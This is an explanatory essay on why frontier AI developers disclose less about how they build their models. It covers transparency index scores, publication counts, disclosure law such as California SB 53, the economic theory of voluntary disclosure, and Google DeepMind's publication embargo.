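# Why frontier AI developers publish less, and what disclosure mandates achieve

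## What AI developers disclose and what a disclosure mandate is

Disclosure by an AI developer means releasing information about how it builds its models, what they can do and what has gone wrong with them. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 2017 Google researchers could publish a new kind of model together with its data sources, settings and code. Frontier developers now keep most of that to themselves, though they publish long documents about safety tests. Governments have begun to impose disclosure mandates, which are legal duties to reveal specified information to the public, to investors or to an authority.

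*California SB 53* (2025), a state law on frontier developers, defines a foundation model as one that learns from a broad data set, has a general range of outputs and can adapt to many distinct tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are foundation models. Model weights, also called parameters, are numbers that training adjusts and that help determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a full copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, such as single additions or multiplications, used to set the weights. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 of these operations.

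### What a developer can release

A developer can release the components of a model and information about how it was made. A research paper describes a method and its results so that other researchers can judge them. Code is the software that trains or runs the model, and training data is the text, images and other material from which the model learns. The training recipe is harder to define. It includes the proportions in which the developer mixes data sources, the settings of the learning algorithm, the order of the training stages and a good deal of accumulated know-how. A rival with the code and data but not the recipe would have to rediscover much of it by experiment. The weights are the finished product, and they reveal little about how the developer arrived at them.

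Other documents concern safety. A system card comes out with a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for instance, covers the tests the company ran before release and compares the model's risks with those of a more capable model already on sale. A system card is usually based on a safety framework, the developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that its framework rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the company would not deploy a model rated high or critical unless safeguards brought the risk down to medium.

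A risk report goes further than a system card by giving the developer's argument about how likely its models are to cause severe harm. Anthropic now issues these reports often enough that Don't Worry About the Vase's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of one of the company's system cards, treats the August 2026 risk report as companion reading. An incident report is narrower and records a particular failure, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model escaping its developer's control.

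A company can share a lot of one of these and little of another. Meta lets anyone download the weights of its models, but it issued no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship at the time, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out. The article therefore calls a model open if its weights are public, and a company transparent if it tells the public a significant amount about its practices. Open developers are more transparent on average, but much of that is due to IBM and AI21 Labs. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models matter more to the field, are quite opaque. Of the thirteen companies studied, only IBM described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it.

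Anthropic, by contrast, does not release the weights of its Claude models but publishes very long system cards. The one for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Yet this *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text that other models generate). That description would fit almost any large language model, so a document's length is a poor guide to how much it reveals about how a model was made.

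In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's internal measurements from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and OpenAI had never done this before, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (2026), in *“模型太强而不敢发布”？*. The figures track how well successive models predict text. Lower scores are better, and they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. The scores show how fast models are improving, which companies normally keep private, but nobody can infer from them the data or method that produced them.

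A statement that a company "publishes less" should specify what it publishes less of. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) reports on a study that counted AI start-ups' scientific papers but left out the blog posts and technical reports where many firms put their results. In the report, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, says the venue matters little as long as a firm releases enough code, data or weights for other people to verify the result and build on it. That is a good test for research results, but it fits safety information less well, because a model's weights don't show whether the company followed its own safety framework.

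### Who receives the information, and who decides

Disclosure also varies by audience. A developer can publish to everyone, report to a regulator, or give access to an evaluator it chooses, and the same fact serves a different purpose in each case.

Publication lets anyone check a claim, including people whom neither the company nor the government would have thought to ask. It also gives information to competitors and would-be attackers, and the company cannot take it back. A confidential report to a regulator avoids these risks. The regulator can act on what it learns, and may learn more because the company has less to fear from disclosure, but everyone else must trust the regulator to read and understand the report. A law can require both kinds of disclosure. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and confidentially send a state office their assessments of the risks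 from using models inside the company.

Access can reveal more than any other kind of disclosure. An embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor with access to a developer's staff, systems or unreleased models, may see things that no company would publish, though the terms of access determine how much the public learns. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern that findings might expose trade secrets. The concern is fair, because an evaluator inside the company will see commercially valuable details that have no bearing on safety. But such control limits the independence that makes outside evaluation valuable. Outside scrutiny means that a developer's claims are checked by people it does not employ and whose conclusions it does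 not control. An evaluator who needs the developer's permission to publish an unwelcome finding meets only the first of these conditions.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that follows what model providers make public, writes in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly concern information that companies share "behind closed doors". It thinks private disclosure alone cannot build public trust. The report covers how thirteen providers document the effects of their models after release. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) summarises its four criteria, which include whether a provider shares information on how people use its models and whether it reports incidents. The company often holds the only data on these matters, so the public has nothing to compare a private answer against.

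A company that discloses voluntarily chooses the content, timing and form, and it can stop. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its flagship model, along with figures for energy and carbon emissions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that a year later the company disclosed none of these for its new flagship, although its overall transparency score had risen steeply since 2023. Public commitments constrain companies a little more. Google had publicly committed to releasing model cards and technical reports, and British lawmakers took the matter up when it was late with those for Gemini 2.5. Even so, Google risked little more than embarrassment.

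A mandate replaces a voluntary promise to disclose with a legal duty and, usually, a penalty for breaking it. California's legislature wanted one because some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. The law may require developers to report only to a government office, not to the public. It also covers only the items it names, so a company can comply fully without disclosing anything else.

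### From the Transformer to GPT-4

Three landmark papers show how AI developers' publication habits changed. In the first, *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), nearly all of them at Google, introduced the Transformer, the neural-network design behind GPT-3, GPT-4 and most later language models. They described the design layer by layer, named the standard translation datasets they trained on, gave the formula for varying the learning rate, and put the code online. A competent rival could have rebuilt the system from the paper, and training the largest model took only three and a half days on eight graphics processors.

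Three years later, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, a far larger model, and still disclosed most of how it was made. They listed five data sources with the size of each and its share of the training mix, though they described two only as "internet-based books corpora" and didn't name the books. They also disclosed that a bug had left some test questions in the training data. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so they identified which benchmark scores readers should discount.

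OpenAI did withhold the weights of GPT-3. Customers used the model through an API, which let their software send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research; the models were too large and expensive for most people to run; and the company could cut off a user who misused the service but could not recall a released model. The year before, it had released GPT-2 in stages because of similar worries about misuse. By 2020, then, OpenAI was already citing both commercial and safety reasons for withholding weights, though it still published a detailed paper on GPT-3.

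How detailed is easiest to see from training compute, because both papers show how to calculate it. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the training time by the number of processors and by the speed of each, which for their largest model comes to about 2.3 × 10^19 operations. Brown and colleagues started from the model instead. For every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Tripling those two operations accounts for the backward pass, in which training works out how to adjust the weights. That gives

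compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 operations.

A reader therefore needs either the hardware and the training time, or the model's size and the amount of data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives none of these.

| | Vaswani and colleagues, 2017 | Brown and colleagues, 2020 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 213 million parameters | 175 billion parameters | withheld |
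| Training data | standard translation sets of 4.5 million and 36 million sentence pairs | five sources, with sizes and shares of the mix | "publicly available" and licensed data, no sources named |
| Hardware | 8 Nvidia P100 processors | Nvidia V100 processors, number not given | withheld |
| Training compute | 2.3 × 10^19 operations | 3.14 × 10^23 operations | withheld |
| Learning settings | given | given | withheld |

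OpenAI described how it made GPT-4 in only a few lines. GPT-4 is a Transformer-style model trained first to predict the next token and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of its answers. One chart plots the model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, against training compute, with compute scaled so that GPT-4 equals 1. Readers can learn that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of its compute, but not how much compute any of the models used.

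The document still contains scores on dozens of professional and academic exams, an admission that parts of one benchmark were inadvertently included in the training data, and an extensive system card on risks ranging from disinformation to weapons proliferation. OpenAI had stopped explaining how it made the model but still reported at length what the model could do and what might go wrong.

OpenAI explained in half a sentence why it was withholding technical details, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Instead of publishing them, it promised to share further details with selected third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh those two considerations against the scientific value of openness. In an interview the same week, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, emphasized the danger of very powerful AI and said of the company's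 earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong" (reprinted in Fortune, 2023).

Readers cannot tell from the omissions alone which reason mattered most. A company afraid of its rivals would hide the model's size, data and training method, and so would a company afraid of helping someone build a dangerous system. A company worried about lawsuits over its training data would also hide the data, although OpenAI did not mention legal exposure. The companies' own statements therefore only partly explain why disclosure fell. A second question is whether a law that compels disclosure gives outsiders information they can use.

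## How much disclosure has fallen, and what the measures miss

GPT-3 and GPT-4 show how one company changed. The main measure for the whole industry is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published three times since October 2023. The average company scored 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's page, lists the 17-point drop first among its findings. But the researchers changed both their questions and their list of companies between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and the change of companies alone accounts for about two-thirds of the drop.

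### How the Index works

The Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company gets one point for each piece of information it makes public. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and human labour. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its use after release. All indicators have equal weight, so a company gets as much credit for publishing its terms of use, which all the companies do, as for disclosing its training compute.

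In 2023 the researchers searched for public information on ten companies and gave each company a chance to rebut its scores. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports addressing every indicator, and fourteen did. In 2025 only seven of the 23 companies they approached agreed to submit reports, so the researchers compiled reports on six more, including Anthropic, and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, disagreed on 138 of 1,300 decisions, and settled those by discussion. The companies could then object to their draft scores or supply more information, and by the end the average score had risen by almost 10 points.

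The score therefore depends partly on how much work a company puts into the Index. Companies could include previously unpublished facts in their 2024 reports, and Wan and colleagues found that companies did so on 16.6 indicators on average. That explains much of the rise from 37 to 58. The improvement was real because the public learned those facts, but it came from researchers asking for them rather than from a change in what companies release with a model.

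The share of companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%, and in 2025 the reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as those researchers compiled. Part of the gap exists because insiders can supply facts that nobody else can find, and probably also because secretive companies are less willing to take part.

### Is the 17-point fall real?

Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. The table shows all of them except AI21 Labs, whose score fell by fewer than 10 points to 66.

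| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 | +31 |

The first six companies in the table lost a total of 93 points, while Writer and IBM together gained 47. With AI21 Labs included, the nine companies had a net loss of 47 to 55 points, or 5 to 6 per company, and their average score fell from about 55 to 49.

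The other 11 or 12 points of the headline fall come from companies joining and leaving. The five that dropped out after 2024 had scored above the average, and losing them lowered the mean by about 3 points. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5, which pulled the mean from 49 down to 41. Because nobody had scored these four before, their very low scores can't show that disclosure declined.

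The decline looks worse than 5 or 6 points for the largest American developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI lost 11 points on average, and Meta accounted for about half of that loss. The two big gains were at companies that sell mainly to other businesses. Over the longer period from 2023 to 2025, however, the six companies that appear in every edition gained an average of 7 points, because AI21 Labs gained 41 and Amazon 27. On this measure, Meta and OpenAI have become less transparent since 2023, falling from the top of this group to the bottom, but Amazon and Anthropic have not.

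The indicators changed even more than the companies did. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, 55 are new, and the researchers made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Several became stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. It must now list the capabilities it specifically optimised the model for in the later stages of training. So a company could publish exactly what it had published a year earlier and lose points.

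At least one change made the scoring more lenient, since a company can now earn a point by saying that it lacks a piece of information and naming the party that has it. This probably helped IBM and Writer, which see little of how their customers use the models. Re-scoring the 2024 documents against the 2025 indicators would separate changes in scoring from changes in disclosure, but Wan and colleagues do not report doing this.

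Mistral's score fell most steeply, for several reasons. The company's flagship in the 2024 edition was Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download, and in 2025 it was Medium 3, a closed model. Mistral also stopped writing its own report. It lost all 15 of its points on data, compute and other inputs, and it's hard to know how many it would have kept if it had taken part.

### Facts that companies stopped giving

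Facts that a company once disclosed and now withholds are better evidence of a decline, because neither stricter questions nor new companies can explain their absence. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute and the size of its training data, which it had put at 1.2 trillion tokens. It also became vaguer about its hardware. In 2024 it listed 768 Nvidia processors and 2,048 Google processors. A year later, for a newer model, it gave only a combined total of roughly 1,500. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025.

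Some of the information that developers no longer publish concerns safety. The GPT-4 system card described how OpenAI enforced its rules for users. Automated classifiers and human reviewers looked for violations, and repeat offenders got warnings, suspensions or bans. The card for o3, a 2025 model, has much less on enforcement. Meta listed the categories of harmful behaviour it considered for Llama 2 but published nothing similar for Llama 4. It also stopped describing the stages of training and the instructions it gave to people who create training data.

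One of the examples, Meta's Llama 4, is weaker than it looks. Meta had earlier reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 processors. For Llama 4 it gave the chip type and a total of 7.38 million processor-hours but not the number of chips, which Wan and colleagues class as a partial regression. But the new figure is more useful for estimating training compute, because that can't be calculated from a chip count without the training time.

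Wan and colleagues offer these cases as examples and don't count how many facts disappeared or were added. The cases show that companies, including one near the top of the ranking, have withdrawn information, but not how common this is.

In the 2025 edition, only IBM and Writer, of the thirteen companies, disclosed how much compute went into the final training run. Both make fairly small models, with IBM putting the total cost of its flagship at $10 million and Writer at $7 million to $8 million. The developers whose models probably used the most compute, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI, were the least forthcoming about it. Several companies had revealed their compute for the first time in their 2024 reports, so disclosure rose before it fell in 2025.

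The 2025 edition covers models that were flagships in May of that year, before penalties under the European Union's AI Act applied. The AI Index, a separate annual survey of the field, covers later models. Its research chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), finds that developers no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

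Frontier developers have stopped reporting parameter counts, which has distorted the public data. Reported counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but they cover only models whose developers still disclose them, so they don't show whether frontier models have stopped growing. Training compute, which outsiders can estimate independently, has continued to rise.

### What counts of research papers can show

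In February 2024, Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that top AI firms were asking employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. For a decade, big technology companies had recruited academics partly by promising they could keep publishing. If that promise has lapsed, the change should be visible in the scientific literature, but the available publication counts are poorly suited to detecting it.

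One of them comes from John Ioannidis, a Stanford scientist who studies how research works. In 2015 he pointed out the lack of peer-reviewed research behind Theranos, a blood-testing start-up whose data turned out to be fraudulent, and he later wondered whether AI companies also lacked such research. In a July 2026 preprint, he and his colleagues examined all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted publications on which a company researcher was the first or corresponding author, a sign that the company had done a substantial part of the work.

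许 reports that the 317 companies had 2,077 publications, comprising 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints. More than half of the companies had none. Together, the companies accounted for about one in a thousand AI papers published in 2025. The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers.

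The study is good evidence that most highly valued AI start-ups add little to the scientific literature, but much weaker evidence about frontier developers. It omits Google because its parent company is publicly traded, and it also omits Meta and Amazon. It doesn't count blog posts or technical reports, and its authorship rule excludes papers that academics led with a company's help. The totals pool all the years, so they don't show whether publishing has declined or distinguish companies that stopped publishing from those that never published.

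The papers that do appear are much better documented than they used to be. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) used a language model to assess all 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 for seven kinds of documentation, including code, datasets, hardware and experimental settings. It checked the model's judgements against human ones. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%.

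They also estimated how many of the results other researchers could reproduce. In an earlier study, researchers had reproduced 86% of papers with open code and data, and 33% of papers with open data alone. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and another 27% had only open data, which gives

estimated share reproducible = 0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% ≈ 64%.

The same calculation for 2014 gives 28%. This estimate is less reliable than the documentation figures because the 86% comes from 7 papers and the 33% from 15. The improvement began before 2019, when the first of the five conferences introduced a reproducibility checklist, so Coakley and colleagues credit a broader movement toward open science more than formal requirements.

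These findings are compatible with growing secrecy among frontier developers. A survey of conference papers covers only what researchers choose to submit. If a company stops submitting work on its best models, that work drops out of the data, and the remaining papers may even be better documented on average. The five conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so a few companies could withdraw without much effect on the totals.

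### What shrank and what grew

Disclosure has fallen most clearly on how companies make frontier models: the training data, compute, number of parameters and code. Some of the same companies now disclose more about what the finished models do and about the rules and safeguards around them. The table shows how uneven the result is, using the share of available points that four large developers earned on six topics in the 2025 Transparency Index.

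| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 8% | 25% | 33% | 33% |
| Size, content and availability of the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Compute | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Safeguards | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Rules for users | 60% | 100% | 80% | 40% |

OpenAI and Anthropic share almost nothing about data and compute but a good deal about risks and safeguards. Meta is closer to the reverse. A single average hides this difference, and a reader who cares about catastrophic risk would rank the four companies differently from one who wants to know whose writing went into the training data.

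Companies do publish more safety documentation, such as Anthropic's very long system cards. They have also begun to publish things that few disclosed before. Eight of the thirteen companies in the 2025 edition of the Index described how they protect model weights from theft. Earlier research found that eleven of sixteen companies that had promised the US government such security had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. Companies made some of the new disclosures because the Index researchers asked for them. Anthropic has also released findings from a million consumer conversations with Claude, which give outsiders some idea of what people use the model for.

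Much of this new material is hard to check. Twelve of the thirteen companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, although OpenAI had investigated this for GPT-3. Just four companies tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out, and only IBM did so in a form that outsiders could reproduce. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all leading developers publish scores on capability benchmarks, but that reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks, which cover matters such as safety, remains patchy.

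The reports in the Transparency Index have grown longer over the years, partly because companies now state that they won't disclose something where they once left a blank. Anthropic did this on 27 of the 100 indicators, Google on 30 and Amazon on 33.

Open-weight releases are a larger exception to the decline. Uploads to Hugging Face have tripled since 2023, according to Stanford HAI. But five companies in the 2025 Index had flagship models with open weights, and only IBM also released the training code.

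Research output has also grown in a form that the paper counts weren't designed for. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. That is more than a third of the total that Ioannidis and his colleagues found for all 317 companies up to 2025, so a simple count would make OpenAI look much more open. The proofs are valuable disclosures because mathematicians can check them without knowing anything about the model, but the manuscripts don't explain how OpenAI built it. IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026) reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal, warned that the release could disrupt research and discourage young scholars.

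The pretraining scores that OpenAI published in November 2026 fit the pattern less well, because they come from the training process, where companies had become most secretive. Anthropic published figures on the same measure in December.

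## Competition as a reason to withhold research

OpenAI gave competition as its first reason for withholding the details of GPT-4. Competition alone can't explain the decision, because companies with many competitors have published research for decades. Google, for example, had competitors in 2017 when it published the Transformer architecture. If competition is why developers now publish less, then publishing must benefit them less than it used to, or help their rivals more.

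### What companies gain from publishing

Many scientists want to publish because papers build their reputations and help them get their next job, so a company that allows publication may be able to hire them for less. Ordinary pay data can hide this trade-off because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing the job offers that each of a group of postdoctoral biologists had received from different employers, which holds ability constant. Offers with more scope for science came with lower pay, even among employers outside universities. The result depends on comparing offers to the same person, which is consistent with differences in ability hiding the trade-off in other data.

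Scientists therefore value the freedom to publish as part of what a job offers, and a company that takes it away should expect to pay more or lose people. It's hard to say how much more, because Stern studied biologists more than twenty years ago and AI companies now compete for researchers with shares. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that these shares can turn early employees into billionaires.

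Publishing also helps a company learn from outside research. Its scientists need to follow that research closely enough to use it, and *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) suggests that writing papers and going to conferences may be the best way to stay in touch with the people doing it. A company can also use papers to show the quality of its work to investors, government agencies and expert customers. Drug companies, for example, use clinical studies to persuade doctors.

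A company that gives away its technology may also get others to build on it, which can make the technology a standard. Meta began releasing the weights of its Llama models in 2023. According to *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026), this gave the company influence over the AI industry even while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. Developers who have built software around one company's models are likely to consider its next one.

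Companies can get some of these benefits without publishing a detailed paper. A blog post reporting high test scores may be enough to impress customers. Scientists deciding where to work, or whether to discuss their own unpublished results with a company's staff, probably expect more detail.

### What happens when rivals use the research

Xerox is the usual example of a company that let others profit from its research. Its research centre in Palo Alto invented the graphical user interface, the windows and icons through which most people came to use computers, but Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from it. Xerox did make a lot of money from the centre's work on laser printing, because it already sold copiers and printers and could use the research in its own products.

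Large American companies did retreat from science in the decades that followed. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi counted 452,297 scientific papers from 1980 to 2006 with at least one author from one of 4,068 listed companies. Publication declined across a range of industries, most clearly in high-quality papers. Part of the decline came from new companies that published little or nothing, but companies with established research programmes also cut back sharply. Investors and acquirers came to value a company's scientific capability less, but they valued patents about as much as before.

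This history is a poor precedent for AI, however. The companies in it published less mostly because they were doing less science. Arora and colleagues could not rule out that companies were doing as much research as before and publishing less of it, but they thought this was unlikely to be the main reason, partly because research's share of corporate R&D spending fell from 28% in 1985 to 21% in 2009. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, are hiring more researchers while saying less about how they make their models. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022 and Anthropic's by 152%, according to figures that Nolan cites from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks where technical staff work.

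The older decline also had causes unrelated to copying. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), an earlier version of the study, linked it to globalisation and to companies concentrating on fewer lines of business. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that inventions from universities and public institutes reduce companies' demand for in-house research.

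*Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) bears more directly on competition because it measured how much rivals used each company's research. It covered 3,807 American manufacturing companies and about 800,000 of their papers from 1980 to 2015. The study treated a patent's citation of a company's paper as a sign that the inventor had used the science. It separated citations in the company's own patents from those in other companies' patents, and gave more weight to citing companies whose products overlapped more with the cited company's.

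Companies published more when their own patents had cited their earlier papers and less when rivals' patents had cited them. In the simplest estimate, a doubling of citations in rivals' patents goes with about 5% fewer papers, and a doubling of citations in the company's own patents with about 5% more. But a busy field can raise both a company's output and its rivals' citations, which would hide some of the reduction in publishing. Arora and colleagues therefore also used differences in R&D tax credits, which lead rivals to patent more for reasons unrelated to the company's own science. In that estimate, a doubling of rivals' citations goes with about 10% fewer papers. Stock-market values followed a similar pattern, with roughly two citations in a company's own patents offsetting three in rivals' patents.

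Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that copying causes companies to publish less. Their measure can't distinguish a company that does less research from one that hides more of it. It also misses any rival that uses an idea without patenting anything, which would matter a lot for AI. Still, the result held up under many changes of method, and companies' research has become more exposed to use by rivals. In 1990 corporate patents were about as likely to cite the company's own research as a rival's, but by 2015 citations to rivals' research were twice as common, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021).

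Most papers never caused this problem. Company patents in the sample cited only about 70,000 of the 800,000 papers, so a company worried about rivals could in principle publish nearly everything and hold back a few. But the papers worth holding back are often the company's best. Papers cited in a company's own patents received an average of 1.1 citations from other companies' patents, while the rest received 0.1.

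### Why silence is not always bad news

Keeping quiet also has a drawback, because outsiders draw conclusions from it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, these conclusions are enough to make everyone disclose.

In a simple model, companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own quality and can prove it, but buyers see only what it discloses. If no company discloses, buyers value each one at the average, 50, so every company above 50 would gain by disclosing. Once those companies have disclosed, buyers know that the rest lie between 0 and 50 and value them at 25. Companies above 25 then gain by disclosing, and this continues until all but the very worst have disclosed without a law requiring it.

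Robert Verrecchia, an accounting scholar, showed in 1983 what stops this process. Suppose disclosure has a proprietary cost, meaning the loss a company suffers because rivals can use what it discloses. Call the cost c. A company of quality v gets v − c if it discloses. If it doesn't, it gets the average value of the silent companies. There is a threshold, t, at which a company is indifferent between the two. The silent companies range from 0 to t and so average t/2, which gives

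t − c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c.

If disclosure costs 10, for instance, a company of quality 15 would keep only 5 by disclosing. Buyers value it at 10 if it discloses nothing, so it stays silent.

| Cost of disclosure | Who discloses | Share silent | Value buyers place on a silent company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | everyone except the very worst | almost none | 0 |
| 10 | companies above 20 | 20% | 10 |
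| 30 | companies above 60 | 60% | 30 |
| 50 or more | nobody | 100% | 50 |

As the cost of disclosure rises, silence does a company less damage. When disclosure is free, buyers assume that a silent company is the worst. At a cost of 50, silence doesn't change how they value the company. This may be why OpenAI's reputation survived its silence about GPT-4, since OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason for it.

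In Verrecchia's model, the cost of disclosure is the same for every company, which is unrealistic for AI because rivals gain most from copying the best methods. If the cost in the example stays at 10 for companies of quality up to 80 but rises to 80 for the best fifth, the best fifth stay silent. Their presence among the silent companies makes silence more attractive to mediocre ones, so every company below about 54 stays silent too. The average value of silent companies rises from 10 to about 44. Nearly three-quarters of companies now disclose nothing, and outsiders can't tell which of them are the best.

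A developer can prove its model's quality by publishing test scores or letting people try it, without explaining how it built the model. The theory therefore predicts that companies will publicize results but withhold their methods, which is roughly the pattern in the Transparency Index. The two companies that did disclose their training compute make models too small for a frontier rival to learn much from.

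### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, built much of its reputation on published breakthroughs. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that the laboratory had made publishing harder. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the opening of the article. "Strategic" papers about generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made Google's Gemini model look worse than others. One current researcher could not imagine the laboratory publishing the Transformer work now.

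DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. In the reply Nolan reports, DeepMind doesn't dispute the embargo. But the scale of the change is hard to judge, because all the scientists spoke anonymously and the article's opening gives no count of delayed or blocked papers.

The embargo is a fairly sensible compromise from the company's point of view. DeepMind gets six months to use an idea before its rivals read about it, and its scientists still get to publish. In Verrecchia's terms, the delay reduces the cost of disclosure but does not eliminate it. It works best for ideas that go out of date quickly, such as a trick for training the current generation of models. It would have done little to protect the Transformer, which was still the basis of rival products years later. To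 keep its lead with an idea that important, a company would have to withhold the paper for much longer.

Some critics expected wider damage. In *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian AI start-up, said it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing projects like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins and doesn't compete with any chatbot, so the embargo as reported might not have applied to it. A change of priorities is probably a greater threat to such projects. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had moved most of the original AlphaFold paper's authors to other work during the previous year, including Gemini. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left.

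If Stern is right that scientists value publication, DeepMind should have found it harder to recruit and keep researchers, and it has. Zeki's data, which cover 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, show that DeepMind made 49% of those companies' hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23 but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Worldwide, it hired about twelve such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions.

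I expect staff losses from the embargo to be concentrated in generative AI, and the data partly fit this. Specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, compared with 15.6% of those who joined, while DeepMind gained expertise in robotics and machine learning for science.

 But rivals also compete hardest for language-model specialists, so the pattern would probably look similar without any embargo.

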